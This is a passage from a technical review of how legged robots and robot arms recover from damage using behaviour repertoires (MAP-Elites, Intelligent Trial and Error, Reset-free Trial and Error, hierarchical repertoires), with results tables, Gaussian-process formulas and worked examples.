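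The 2015 results suggest that much of the two weeks of computing brought only modest gains. MAP-Elites had filled 68% of the cells after one million evaluations. In a separate set of simulations, the team tested maps built with three million evaluations, which would take roughly one day at the same rate. With these maps, robots that had lost a leg reached a median speed of 0.241 metres per second after 17 trials, compared with 0.26 for robots using the full maps.

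A method that computes a new gait after the damage could avoid this preparation. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (Farghdani and Chhabra, 2025) proposes a training-free algorithm of this kind for robots that have partly or completely lost the use of some legs. A repertoire is less tied to one type of damage. Cully and colleagues simulated only an intact robot on flat ground, so their map includes no faults. After damage, the robot uses the stored speeds as first guesses and corrects them by testing.

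Those speeds also leave out much of how each gait behaves. A gait that covers a good distance in five seconds and then slowly turns sideways looks as good in the map as one that keeps going straight. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) instead emphasizes how a candidate gait is likely to behave when the robot repeats it.

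### Choosing the behaviour descriptor

The descriptor determines which differences between gaits the map preserves. Foot-contact time suits leg damage because each leg has its own dimension. For any leg, a fifth of the cells (3,125) are for gaits in which that foot never touches the ground, and another fifth are for gaits in which it touches the ground about a quarter of the time. When Cully and colleagues removed the middle left leg, some of the gaits that still worked well came from these two groups.

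Other descriptors also worked. In simulation, the team tried ten alternatives, including the tilt of the body, the energy used by each leg and the force of each foot on the ground. After the robot lost a leg and ran 17 trials, its median speed ranged from 0.204 to 0.241 metres per second, depending on the descriptor. To imitate a designer with no insight into the problem, the team also drew six numbers at random from the 63 that made up all the descriptors. The median speed was then 0.232 metres per second, only 4% below the figure for foot contact. Cully and colleagues concluded that the choice of descriptor is not critical.

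The difference is larger among the slowest runs. With foot contact, the slowest 5% of runs ended at 0.19 metres per second or less. That figure was 0.14 with randomly drawn descriptors and 0.08 with the relative force on each foot. These cases may matter more than the median for a robot that has to recover once, from one particular fault.

The random descriptors were also likely to include information relevant to the simulated faults, which were all missing legs. Of the 63 numbers, 48 measure something about an individual leg, so a typical draw of six included four or five of them. The test therefore provides little evidence of how a random descriptor would cope with a jammed knee or a faulty encoder. However, a descriptor with only three numbers, all measuring how far the body strayed from a steady straight path, matched the median for foot contact without measuring any leg directly.

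The method failed more clearly on a robotic arm with eight joints that had to drop a ball into a bin. The descriptor was the position of the gripper, and performance during map-building was higher when the joint angles were more alike. The arm reached the bin in every run under 12 of 14 types of damage, but in only 60% and 80% of runs under the other two. The arm shapes that would have worked after these two types of damage were too different from those in the map.

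An arm can often reach the same point by bending to the left or to the right. Because the descriptor ignores this difference, both shapes belong to the same cell, and the map keeps only the one with the more even joint angles. If damage rules out that shape, the map no longer contains the other one.

Foot-contact time also fails to distinguish some gaits. A tripod gait and a hop on all six legs can both keep each foot on the ground half the time, so they would share a cell. So would two gaits that differ only in how much they bend the knee. If the faster one needs a large bend, the map discards the stiff-kneed gait that a robot with a jammed knee could have used.

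Adding numbers to the descriptor would separate such cases, but the grid would grow quickly. A descriptor with one number for each of a four-legged robot's twelve joints, at five levels each, would have 244 million cells, about six times the number of evaluations in the 2015 run. Later versions of MAP-Elites avoid this growth by fixing the number of cells in advance and spreading them evenly over the range of behaviours. With many dimensions, each cell covers a wide range of behaviours, so the grid again loses some useful distinctions.

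### How the controller and map size affect the repertoire

Mailer, Nitschke and Raw (2021), in *Evolving Gaits for Damage Control in a Hexapod Robot*, identified the number of cells in the map as a critical setting. Pouroullis, Blore and colleagues (2025), also from the University of Cape Town, varied both this number and the type of controller in *Automating Damage Recovery in a Legged Robot*. They tested five types of controller, with maps of 5,000 to 40,000 cells, on a simulated hexapod with one or two failed legs. The team ran each combination 20 times, with 40 million evaluations per run. The total of 16 billion evaluations would have taken about 15 years on the computer that built the 2015 map.

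The simplest controller moved each foot along a designed path. Another used 18 linked oscillators, one per joint, to produce rhythmic movement. A third repeated a pattern at each joint and restarted it when the foot touched the ground. The remaining two were neural networks that received the joint angles and a clock signal and set new joint angles. In one, the search could change each connection individually. In the other, a second network calculated the strength of each connection from the positions of the joints on the body.

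The table gives Pouroullis and colleagues' quality-diversity scores, which rise with the number of filled cells and the speed of the gaits in them.

| Controller | 5,000 cells | 10,000 cells | 20,000 cells | 40,000 cells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Designed foot paths | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Linked oscillators | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Patterns restarted by foot contact | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
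| Network with connections set by position | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Network with individual connections | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

Pouroullis and colleagues attribute the pattern to symmetry. If the positions of the joints determine the connections, legs in corresponding places tend to move in corresponding ways. Earlier studies found this helpful for intact robots, but a robot with a dead leg on one side needs an irregular gait. The best evidence for this explanation is the comparison between the two networks, because they had the same inputs and outputs. Pouroullis and colleagues suggest that the oscillators did badly for a similar reason, but the oscillators, unlike the networks, also had no sensor input. Rhythmic control without sensors can't be the whole problem, since Cully and colleagues used it too and found usable gaits for a physical robot with missing legs. However,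 their controllers had separately set parameters for each leg.

Four of the five controllers scored best with maps of 5,000 or 10,000 cells. Pouroullis and colleagues attribute this to stronger competition for each cell in a small map. But every map had the same total number of evaluations, so a map of 5,000 cells received 8,000 evaluations per cell and a map of 40,000 cells received only 1,000. With more evaluations, the larger maps might score as well. All of these results come from simulation.

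### Newer ways to build a repertoire

MAP-Elites is easy to speed up with more hardware, because each candidate can be simulated independently of the others. Pouroullis and colleagues processed candidates in batches of 2,390. Simulators that run on graphics processors can handle thousands of robots at once. Gravina and colleagues used 8,192 simulated robots to train Kyon. Even if the simulation ran only in real time, that many robots would finish 40 million five-second walks in less than seven hours.

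Random changes work well for a controller with 36 parameters but much less well for a neural network with hundreds of thousands, even with faster simulation. Gradient methods calculate how to adjust every parameter at once to increase the expected reward. Some researchers keep the MAP-Elites grid but replace some of the random changes with gradient steps.

Other researchers train one network to produce all the behaviours. This skill-conditioned policy receives the robot's sensor readings and a descriptor of the behaviour it should produce. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a four-legged robot with the descriptor (0.8, 0.3, 0.8, 0.3), which means that the left feet should be on the ground 80% of the time and the right feet 30%, which may be a limp. Training maximises the reward while keeping the average behaviour close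 to the requested descriptor. One network also needs less storage than a separate policy for each behaviour. If a policy had 200,000 parameters, storing 13,000 separate policies would take 2.6 billion numbers.

The saving can make it harder to recover from damage. Grillotti and colleagues found that, because all the behaviours come from the same network, some had similar gaits and relied on the same limbs. A fault in one of those limbs can spoil many behaviours at once.

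The robot can also learn the descriptor from data. Grillotti and colleagues' system, URSA, uses an autoencoder to compress joint angles and body height into two numbers, and treats different values of these numbers as different behaviours. Training on a single graphics processor, it built a repertoire of 4,096 descriptors from five hours of movement by a physical Unitree A1. That is far less experience than the six simulated years used to build the 2015 map, but each entry is only a target descriptor given to the same policy, and many may produce almost the same gait.

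A learned descriptor still depends on the designer's choice of inputs. Grillotti and colleagues warn that leaving out the rear leg joints would probably produce less varied rear leg movements and worse performance after damage to those legs. They also found it hard to predict which inputs would be best.

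## Searching the repertoire after damage

On the six-legged robot used by Cully and colleagues, one trial took about eight seconds, so testing all 13,000 stored gaits after damage would have taken 29 hours. Their method, Intelligent Trial and Error, needed a median of eight trials. Each trial tests one gait and corrects the predictions for similar ones.

The robot searches for a new gait without diagnosing the damage. In Loria's *Press material for "Robots that can adapt like animals"*, the researchers compare this to limping on a painful knee without knowing what is wrong with it. The robot measures only how far it has walked, so it can also adapt to problems other than damage. When the researchers' university waxed the floor, a well-tested gait stopped working. The robot searched for a few minutes and found a gait that worked on the wax.

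### Correcting the map

The stored speeds, simulated for an intact robot, serve as the prior, which is what the robot expects of its gaits before it tests them on the damaged body. Intelligent Trial and Error corrects them with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value and its uncertainty from nearby measurements. The model learns only the map's error, meaning the difference between measured and stored speeds. Its prediction for a gait x is

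μ(x) = P(x) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (m − p)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- P(x) is the speed stored in the map for gait x.
- m is the list of speeds measured in the trials so far.
- p is the list of speeds that the map gave for those same gaits, so m − p lists the map's errors.
- k(x) is the list of correlations between gait x and each tested gait. The superscript T turns this list on its side for the multiplication.
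- K is the table of correlations among the tested gaits, with a small allowance for measurement noise (0.001) added along its diagonal. K⁻¹ is its inverse.

After one trial, and with negligible noise, the formula reduces to

new prediction = stored speed + correlation × (measured speed − stored speed)

From the second trial on, the inverse prevents double counting. Suppose two tested gaits were both 0.26 metres per second slower than their stored speeds, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with the other and with a third, untested gait. Adding the two corrections separately would lower the third gait's predicted speed by 0.42 metres per second, more than either observed error. The formula lowers it by 0.23, because the two trials provided much of the same information.

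The uncertainty σ(x) follows from

σ²(x) = 1 − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

It starts at 1 for every gait and falls towards zero for gaits close to a tested one.

The correlations depend on the distance d between two gaits' behaviour descriptors, which for this robot are the six foot-contact times:

correlation = (1 + √5 d/ρ + 5d²/3ρ²) × e^(−√5 d/ρ)

The constant ρ sets how widely the result of one trial affects predictions for other gaits, and Cully and colleagues used 0.4. Two gaits that differ by 0.25 in the contact time of one foot then have a correlation of 0.75. The correlation drops to 0.27 if they differ by 0.25 in all six feet, and to 0.06 if one foot is always on the ground in one gait and never in the other. When a gait fails because it relies on a missing leg, the predictions therefore fall for gaits that use the legs in similar proportions and change little for gaits that keep that leg in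 the air.

In simulations by Cully and colleagues, larger values of ρ made the search faster but reduced the robot's final speed. At 0.4, one trial noticeably changed the predictions for about 10% of the map, and at 0.8 it changed about 80%. Below 0.25, the search rarely finished within 20 trials because it had to check too many separate groups of gaits. Raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.8 reduced the median final speed from 0.25 to 0.22 metres per second.

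### Choosing a gait and stopping

Once the robot's performance has dropped far enough to trigger a search, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Score every gait in the map as its predicted speed plus 0.05 times its uncertainty, and pick the gait with the highest score.
2. Run that gait on the damaged robot for five seconds and measure its speed.
3. Update the predictions and uncertainties for the whole map.
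4. Stop if the fastest gait tested so far reaches at least 90% of the highest speed now predicted for any gait. Otherwise return to step 1.

The uncertainty term gives untested kinds of gait a small advantage. Cully and colleagues kept its multiplier low because they had already explored the possibilities in simulation when building the map. They also capped the search at 20 trials, after which the robot would use the fastest gait it had tested.

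A small example has three gaits, with stored speeds of 0.30 m/s for A, 0.28 m/s for B and 0.24 m/s for C. The correlation is 0.8 between A and B, and 0.1 between C and each of the others. Noise is negligible.

| Gait | Stored speed | First score | Prediction after A yields 0.04 | Uncertainty | Second score | Prediction after C yields 0.21 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.30 | 0.350 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
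| B | 0.28 | 0.330 | 0.072 | 0.600 | 0.102 | 0.072 |
| C | 0.24 | 0.290 | 0.214 | 0.995 | 0.264 | 0.210 |

All three gaits start with the same uncertainty, so the robot tries A, the fastest in the map. A reaches a speed of only 0.04, which is 0.26 below its stored speed. B's prediction falls by 0.8 × 0.26 to 0.072, and C's falls by 0.1 × 0.26 to 0.214. The best measured speed, 0.04, is far below 90% of 0.214, so the search continues with C. A robot that worked down the list of stored speeds would have tried B next.

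C yields 0.21. No other gait has a prediction above that, and 0.21 exceeds 90% of itself, so the search stops after two trials.

The robot never tested B. The model treated A's failure as strong evidence against B because the two gaits have similar foot-contact times. But if A failed because of a jammed knee that B hardly bends, the robot might still have walked at 0.25 using B. A faulty measurement would also affect predictions for similar gaits. Because the model allows for little noise, one reading that is far too low can rule out a whole group of working gaits. Cully and colleagues considered this a minor problem because such readings were infrequent and the search could move on to another gait that worked.

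### A relative stopping rule

The stopping rule compares the fastest gait found so far with the highest speed the map still predicts, so the search can end with a slow gait if both speeds are low. If the highest remaining prediction is 0.05 metres per second, a gait measured at 0.045 ends the search, even though it is no faster than the hand-designed gait was on the robot with serious leg damage.

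In the example above, suppose C had yielded 0.02 instead of 0.21. B's prediction would have fallen slightly to 0.068, and the robot would have tried B next. If B then yielded 0.045, no gait would have a higher prediction, and the search would end at a speed that is useless for most tasks. Meeting the stopping rule means that further searching is unlikely to help much, but the robot may still be unable to do its job.

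A designer could add an absolute minimum. For example, if no prediction exceeded 0.10 metres per second, the robot could stop searching and switch to a simple prepared fallback, such as lying down or calling for help. Cully and colleagues used an absolute criterion for their robotic arm, which kept searching until its gripper came within 5 cm of the centre of a bin. If the arm never got that close, it had clearly failed. The walking robot's rule included no such test for failure.

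The rule also relies on the predictions. If early failures lower the predictions for gaits that would have worked, the search stops too soon. Predictions that stay too high prolong the search, though this was rare in the physical tests, where only 2 of 240 runs reached the cap of 20 trials.

### Tests on the physical robots

Cully and colleagues tested the six-legged robot in six conditions: intact, with four kinds of serious damage, and with a makeshift repair to one leg. In each condition, they ran the search five times with each of eight separately built maps, for 240 runs in total. The table compares the median speed after the search with the speed of the hand-designed gait in the same condition. The range covers the middle 90% of runs, from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

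| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | After the search (m/s) | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.26–0.36 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.18–0.31 |
| One leg unpowered | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.18–0.26 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17–0.26 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.12–0.24 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.21–0.33 |

With a leg shortened by half, the robot walked as fast as the intact robot did with the hand-designed gait. This comparison slightly overstates the recovery, because the search also found a faster gait for the intact robot. The four damaged robots recovered between 53% and 75% of that faster gait's speed.

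Across the four kinds of serious damage, the search took a median of 8 trials and 66 seconds. Almost all of that time went on the trials, which involved getting into position, walking for five seconds, coming to rest and calculating the distance. Choosing the next gait took a fraction of a second. According to the paper's summary, the robot adapts in less than two minutes. This is true of most runs, but the slowest 5% took 134 seconds or longer. The repaired robot needed a median of 3.5 trials and 29 seconds.

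The arm test differed in that the arm had to reach a particular place. After the researchers chose the bin's location, the prior for each entry in the arm's map was the distance between the stored gripper position and the bin. The first trial therefore used the joint angles that would have put an intact arm's gripper over the bin. If a joint was stuck at 45 degrees or permanently offset by that amount, the gripper ended up elsewhere, and the Gaussian process corrected the expected distances for nearby entries.

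Cully and colleagues tested a robot arm with 14 combinations of stuck and offset joints, using 15 maps for each combination. In 12 of the combinations, the median search took fewer than 11 trials, or under half a minute. The success rates in the paper's supplement amount to nine failures in 210 runs, all under the two hardest combinations, although press material from Loria claims that the arm "always figured out a way" to do its task.

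### How much each part of the method contributes

Cully and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They did this in simulation because testing on hardware would have taken months and repeatedly worn out or broken the robot. Each version of the method had 480 runs, and in every run the simulated robot had lost one of its six legs. The table gives median speeds in metres per second.

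| Version | After 17 trials | After 150 trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Random choice of gaits from the map | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Gaussian process on the map, without the stored speeds as prior | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Policy gradient, starting from a random gait in the map | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Gaussian process on the 36 controller parameters, no map | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Policy gradient on the 36 parameters, no map | 0.02 | 0.06 |

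A policy gradient estimates which small changes to a gait would make it faster, then adjusts the gait accordingly. Each adjustment took 15 trials here, so 17 trials allowed only one.

Most of the benefit came from the map. Picking gaits from it at random and keeping the fastest reached 81% of the full method's speed within 17 trials, whereas neither search method found a useful gait without the map, even after 150 trials. Random picking works so well because the map contains only the best gait found for each cell, and many of these gaits lose little speed when a leg is missing.

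The Gaussian process helped only when combined with the stored speeds. Without them, it did no better than random choice because it first had to learn which regions of the map were fast. It had only 17 trials, and testing just two values for each of the six contact times would have taken 64.

These simulations probably make the prior look more accurate than it would be on a physical robot. The researchers used the same simulator that was used to build the maps, removed a leg and added random errors to the measured speeds, so only the damage made the stored speeds systematically wrong. On a physical robot, the stored speeds can be wrong even when the body is intact.

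### The transfer assumption

The prior is useful only if gaits that avoid using the damaged part perform about as well as the map predicts. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) makes the same assumption for an earlier method, and acknowledges that keeping the intact robot's model can produce slightly less efficient gaits.

The physical results support the assumption for leg damage. Using the intact robot's map, the robot found gaits faster than 0.15 metres per second in a typical run under every condition, including the loss of two legs. The assumption also held under some changes in the surroundings. In simulation, robots that had lost a leg found gaits faster than 0.2 metres per second in fewer than 15 trials on slopes of up to 10 degrees either way, although the map was made for flat ground. Results were worse on steeper slopes, which Cully and colleagues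 blame mainly on the simple controller and limited sensors.

A gait that keeps a leg off the ground may still need that leg's motors to work. In a gait where the middle left foot never touches the ground, the simulated robot uses its motors to hold that leg up. The gait works just as well if the leg has broken off, but a leg that has lost power hangs down and may drag. The physical robot recovered about equally well in both cases, so the search found gaits that could cope with an unpowered leg. However, the stored speeds are less reliable for an unpowered leg than for a missing one.

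If a failing battery weakens all 18 motors, every gait in the map relies on faulty parts. The gaits that were fastest before the fault may still be the fastest, but the reasoning behind the transfer assumption no longer applies. A robot with little redundancy has the same problem after a single fault.

The map can also be wrong before anything breaks. In a test on a physical damaged hexapod, *Adaptive Prior Selection for Repertoire-based Online Adaptation in Robotics* (2019) found that even a repertoire built for the exact damage matched the robot's real behaviour poorly, because the simulation differed from reality. A search that tests gaits can correct such errors, but doing so uses some of its trials.

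Searching a narrow set of gaits after damage may work less well than keeping the default gait. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* compared several recovery methods on a simulated hexapod in 108 tasks where a leg came off, lost its lower part or locked. One method, a search modelled on Intelligent Trial and Error, used the intact robot's performance as its prior and chose from 24 gaits, all generated around the intact robot's best gait. The paper scores the final gait from 0 to 1 for speed, straightness, energy use and stability. The reported differences imply that this search scored about 0.02 lower than keeping the default gait and ended with a nearly useless gait about 10 percentage points more often.

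According to the paper, this search does not reproduce the original method. It used two dozen variations on one good gait instead of a map of 13,000 deliberately different ones, and few of those variations may have avoided relying on the damaged leg. Most trials lasted 1.5 seconds or less, which leaves little time for a gait's weaknesses to appear. The result is therefore weak evidence against Intelligent Trial and Error, but it shows that searching with the intact robot's predictions can leave a robot worse off than doing nothing.

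*Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors* (2016) warns that such searches can also damage the robot further by trying movements too extreme for its mechanics.

### Choosing between several maps

One way to deal with a misleading map is to give the robot several. Pautrat, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2017), in *Bayesian Optimization with Automatic Prior Selection for Data-Efficient Direct Policy Search*, built 15 maps for an intact hexapod and 15 for each of the six ways it could lose one leg. Each of the 105 maps took a day to build on a 16-core computer. During the search, the robot uses its trial results to choose which map to rely on.

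Choosing the map that best fits the results so far would be a mistake. The first few trials after damage often go badly, and the best fit to a series of failures is a map in which nothing works. Pautrat and colleagues therefore multiply two quantities for each map:

score = likelihood of the measured speeds under the map × expected improvement

The expected improvement is the average amount by which the most promising gait in the map should beat the best speed measured so far, counting any shortfall as zero.

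In the earlier example, gait A reached a speed of 0.04 instead of the expected 0.30. Suppose another map, built for a robot with a missing leg, predicts a speed of 0.05 for A. If the maps' errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the measurement is about 29 times as likely under the missing-leg map as under the original one. A third map that predicts 0.04 for every gait fits better still, but it predicts almost no improvement from switching gaits. The robot chooses the missing-leg map if that map also contains a gait with a good predicted speed.

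In simulation, choosing between maps beat searching a single map of the intact robot when the robot was missing a middle leg, which one of the maps represented. The two methods did equally well when two legs were shortened, which no map represented. On a physical hexapod, choosing between maps gave faster gaits both for a missing rear leg, which the maps covered, and for a shortened rear leg, which they didn't. The physical comparison had only five runs per condition.

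Better predictions may not explain all of the gain, because several maps together also contain more gaits than a single map. In tests on stairs, the method beat even a search that used a single map built for those stairs. Pautrat and colleagues attribute this to the method having five such maps to choose from. Building maps for particular kinds of damage gives up part of the original method's appeal, which was that nobody had to list the possible damage in advance.

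### Diversity against quality

Grillotti and colleagues trained URSA for five hours on a Unitree A1. Learning its repertoire on the real robot avoids one source of error. URSA's prior is the policy's estimate of the reward each behaviour earns, based on experience with that robot. After damage, it searches 512 behaviours with a version of Intelligent Trial and Error, using eight trials and no additional training.

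Grillotti and colleagues compared URSA with two other learning methods. DayDreamer learns a single way of walking. DOMiNiC learns eight, each of which must earn at least 90% of the best policy's reward. The faults ranged from one failed joint to the complete failure of one or two legs. They report that URSA beat all baselines in five of nine damage cases in simulation and three of five on the physical robot. With the eight-trial search, URSA beat both other methods in simulation when a joint in the upper leg failed. DOMiNiC did better under some of the more severe damage, such as whole-leg failures.

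The last result is surprising, because severe damage should favour a diverse repertoire. Suppose that on the intact robot the best gait earns a reward of 1.0 and a limp that spares one leg earns 0.4. If losing that leg cuts the best gait's reward by half, to 0.5, it still earns more than the limp. If the loss cuts it by 70%, to 0.3, the limp earns more. DOMiNiC's 90% requirement would have excluded the limp from its eight gaits, so the requirement should hurt performance most when the damage is worst.

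Grillotti and colleagues attribute part of URSA's weakness to its single network, because some of the behaviours it produces depend on the same limbs. Some of URSA's training also goes to behaviours that hardly move the robot forwards. A large repertoire can therefore lack a gait that works well after damage, and a few strong gaits may then retain more of their performance.

The number of trials may also matter. Eight trials are enough to test every DOMiNiC gait but only 1.6% of URSA's 512 behaviours, so URSA depends far more on its prior. To separate a poor repertoire from a poor search, Grillotti and colleagues also ran every URSA behaviour on the simulated damaged robot and recorded the best result. If that result is good but the eight-trial result is poor, the search missed a suitable behaviour; if both are poor, the repertoire didn't contain one. They attribute DOMiNiC's advantage under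 severe damage to its requirement that gaits be near-optimal, which suggests that the advantage comes from the repertoire.

This is evidence against sacrificing quality for diversity, not against diversity itself. Even the unusual gaits in the 2015 map had been selected over many competitors, whereas URSA divided five hours of real-world movement among hundreds of behaviours.

The physical results are also much less certain than the simulated ones. The simulated comparison used five independent runs, but the physical one used only two, and the median of two runs is the midpoint between them. One more run could change the count of three wins in five. The clearest physical result is the comparison with DayDreamer, which had specialised in one way of walking forwards and performed much worse when a front leg failed. URSA did better than DayDreamer in every damage case except failures of the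 right rear leg.

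## Recovering while carrying on with the task

Intelligent Trial and Error can find a gait that works on a damaged robot, but someone has to return the robot to its starting position after each trial. Without these resets, the robot would travel about eight metres over eight five-second trials at 0.2 metres per second. The search also does not account for walls and obstacles, because it selects the next gait mainly by predicted speed.

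Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues designed Reset-free Trial and Error (RTE) so that a damaged robot can get out of a building without anyone diagnosing the damage first. An operator sets a series of targets, and the robot learns from its own movements while it walks towards them, so each trial is also a step of the task.

### Planning with movements that have changed

RTE needs a repertoire of movements to different places, whereas the 2015 map held thousands of ways to walk forwards. RTE's behaviour descriptor is the robot's position after three seconds, relative to where it started. For a hexapod, 100,000 simulated evaluations produced about 1,500 movements. When several controllers reach the same place, MAP-Elites keeps the one that leaves the robot facing closest to the direction of a smooth circular path.

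After damage, the robot repeats five steps:

1. Measure its position and orientation.
2. Predict where each stored movement would now take it. The simulated displacements serve as the prior, and Gaussian processes correct the distance forwards, the distance sideways and the turn.
3. Plan a sequence of movements to the target that avoids obstacles.
4. Carry out only the first movement, for three seconds.
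5. Compare the result with the prediction, update the Gaussian processes and return to step 1.

Step 3 uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible movement sequences. In each round, it follows branches that have scored well or rarely been tried, adds a movement, and draws a random outcome from the Gaussian processes' predictions. It then simulates random movements to estimate how the sequence might end, and uses the total reward to update the scores along the branch. If a movement's outcome is uncertain, some of the random draws end in an obstacle, which lowers the movement's average score.

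The reward is 100 for reaching the target and −1,000 for a collision, and each additional movement multiplies later rewards by 0.9. Reaching the target on the third movement scores 81, and reaching it on the sixth scores 59. Suppose the shorter route passes close to a wall that the robot might hit on its second movement, which would score −900. The longer route then scores higher on average if the chance of a collision on the shorter one is more than about 2%.

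The corrections let the robot reuse movements that have gone wrong. *Adaptive Prior Selection for Repertoire-based Online Adaptation in Robotics* gives the example of a command that should move the robot forwards but makes it turn right because a leg is damaged. The table works through an invented case with RTE's hexapod settings and negligible noise. Under those settings, two movements whose stored end points are 10 cm apart have a correlation of about 0.5.

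| Movement | Stored end point | Prediction after testing "forward" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward | 30 cm ahead | 20 cm ahead, 20 cm right |
| Slight left | 30 cm ahead, 10 cm left | 25 cm ahead |
| Sharp left | 30 cm ahead, 30 cm left | almost unchanged |

The robot can now use "forward" whenever its route bends right, and "slight left" is its best estimate of the command for going straight. Intelligent Trial and Error would have recorded the forward command as a slow gait and tried another.

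### Results with Reset-free Trial and Error

Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues compared RTE with the same planner without learning. Like RTE, this baseline replanned from the robot's measured position after every movement, but it kept using the simulated displacements. The table shows the median number of movements ("episodes" in the paper) needed to reach each target. The results for the simulated hexapod are from flat ground and use one of two repertoires.

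| Robot and damage | Intact robot | RTE | Planning without learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated wheeled robot, one wheel at half speed | 14.1 | 22.3 | 32.1 |
| Simulated hexapod, shortened middle leg | 7.7 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| Simulated hexapod, shortened back leg | 7.7 | 10.2 | 12.3 |
| Simulated hexapod, shortened back leg and missing middle leg | 7.7 | 13.4 | 17.6 |
| Physical hexapod, missing middle leg, first arena | not reported | 13 | 28 |
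| Physical hexapod, missing middle leg, second arena | not reported | 18 | 25 |

The share of ability recovered is the intact robot's count divided by the damaged robot's. The wheeled robot recovered 63% with RTE and 44% without learning. Across both repertoires, on flat and rough ground, the simulated hexapod recovered 52–80% with RTE and 38–68% without learning.

A third method used no repertoire and instead modelled the effects of the controller's parameters directly. It needed 26 movements per target on the wheeled robot, whose controller has only two parameters. On the hexapod, whose controller has 36, it never reached a target within the limit of 100 movements. The repertoire is therefore more useful when the controller is more complex.

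Learning helped more on the physical robot than in simulation. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues attribute this to the simulator's errors, which RTE had to correct along with the effects of the damage. Without results from an intact physical robot, the effects of the simulator's errors and the damage are hard to separate. Each arena also had only five runs.

The task was easier in the experiments than it would be in a damaged building, because external motion-capture cameras tracked the robot and the planner had a map of the obstacles. A robot relying on its own sensors might misjudge its position, particularly if a missing leg made it slip. RTE would then treat the error as a change in the movement's effect and apply the wrong correction to similar movements.

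Planning was also slow, taking up to a minute per movement. If each plan took 40 seconds, a hexapod that needed 13 movements to reach a target would walk for 39 seconds and stand still for almost nine minutes. The computation for the Gaussian processes grows with the cube of the number of results, so doubling the number of movements multiplies it by about eight. In practice, this limited RTE to a few hundred movements.

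RTE also assumes that a movement has the same effect wherever the robot starts it. This is a reasonable approximation if the robot can pause between movements and the ground doesn't change much. The simulated hexapod still reached its targets on rough ground with a repertoire made for flat ground, though its results varied more between repertoires.

### Hierarchical repertoires

RTE normally stores only one way to reach each place. If that movement relies on a missing leg, predicting more accurately where it ends doesn't help the robot reach the original destination. Storing several versions of each movement that use the legs differently would give the robot alternatives, but the number of versions grows exponentially with the number of legs. Classing each of six feet as mostly used or mostly unused gives 2⁶ = 64 patterns, so a grid of 10,000 destinations would need 640,000 cells.

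*Hierarchical Quality-Diversity for Online Damage Recovery* (Allard, Smith and colleagues, 2022) introduced Hierarchical Trial and Error, which divides the repertoire into three layers instead.

- The bottom layer stores one-second movements of a single leg.
- The middle layer combines six leg movements into a one-second walk. It stores walks by how far the robot moves and turns, and by which feet touch the ground for more than 30% of the time.
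- The top layer combines three of these walks into a three-second movement and stores it by destination.

Reusing short movements saves space because a hundred one-second walks can form a million three-second sequences. Each three-second movement in the top layer specifies only how far the robot should move and turn during each second, and the robot chooses a foot-contact pattern when it carries out the movement. The number of patterns still doubles with every added leg, but this enlarges only the middle layer.

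After four million simulated evaluations, the single-layer repertoire with foot-contact patterns held about 72,500 movements but covered only about 2,530 destinations. The top layer of the hierarchical repertoire covered about 2,980 destinations with one entry each. Not every entry works with all 64 patterns, since some patterns are physically impossible, such as walking without using any legs.

During the task, RTE plans with the top layer as usual. A separate Gaussian process learns which foot-contact patterns bring the robot closest to its intended destination, and the robot uses this to choose a pattern. If the right middle leg is missing, for example, patterns that rely on it should produce large errors, making the robot less likely to choose them.

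Allard and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze, with either one leg or both middle legs blocked in the air. *Online Damage Recovery for Physical Robots with Hierarchical Quality-Diversity* (Allard, Smith and colleagues, 2022), an extended paper, reports a later test in a similar maze, using a physical hexapod with its right middle leg removed. The table gives the number of three-second movements needed to finish the maze. The 75th percentile shows how the methods performed in harder cases.

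| Method | Simulation, median | Simulation, 75th percentile | Physical robot, median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical repertoire | 24 | 32 | 26 |
| RTE, one movement per destination | 28 | 40 | 53 |
| RTE, single layer with foot-contact patterns | 32 | 39 | 46 |
| Hierarchical repertoire, damage known in advance | 19 | 24 | not tested |

The reported 20% saving in the hardest simulated cases is a drop from 40 movements to 32. The saving was 18% compared with the single-layer repertoire with foot-contact patterns, which needed 39. The first paper also reports 57% fewer complete failures than ordinary RTE, counting any run not finished within 80 movements as a failure. The extended paper gives a 78% reduction but the same median results, so the exact figure is uncertain.

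Most of the benefit seems to come from having a choice of patterns, and less of it from learning which one to use. In simulation, the method needed a median of 23 movements when it learned which patterns worked and 25 when it chose them at random. On the physical robot, the figures were 26 and 32, but this difference was not statistically significant. The results with known damage suggest that choosing patterns better could still save several movements.

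On the physical robot, the hierarchical repertoire needed 43% fewer movements than the best RTE version. RTE with the large single-layer repertoire took more than four times as long as the hierarchical repertoire, mainly because its planner had to evaluate many more movements. As in the earlier experiments, the robot depended on motion capture and a known map.

Luck in building the repertoire also mattered. Allard and colleagues tested each method four times with each of four separately built repertoires. Ordinary RTE needed a median of 28 movements with one repertoire, but more than 50 with each of the other three. The sixteen runs are therefore much weaker evidence than they would be if each had used its own repertoire.

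### Choosing among several repertoires

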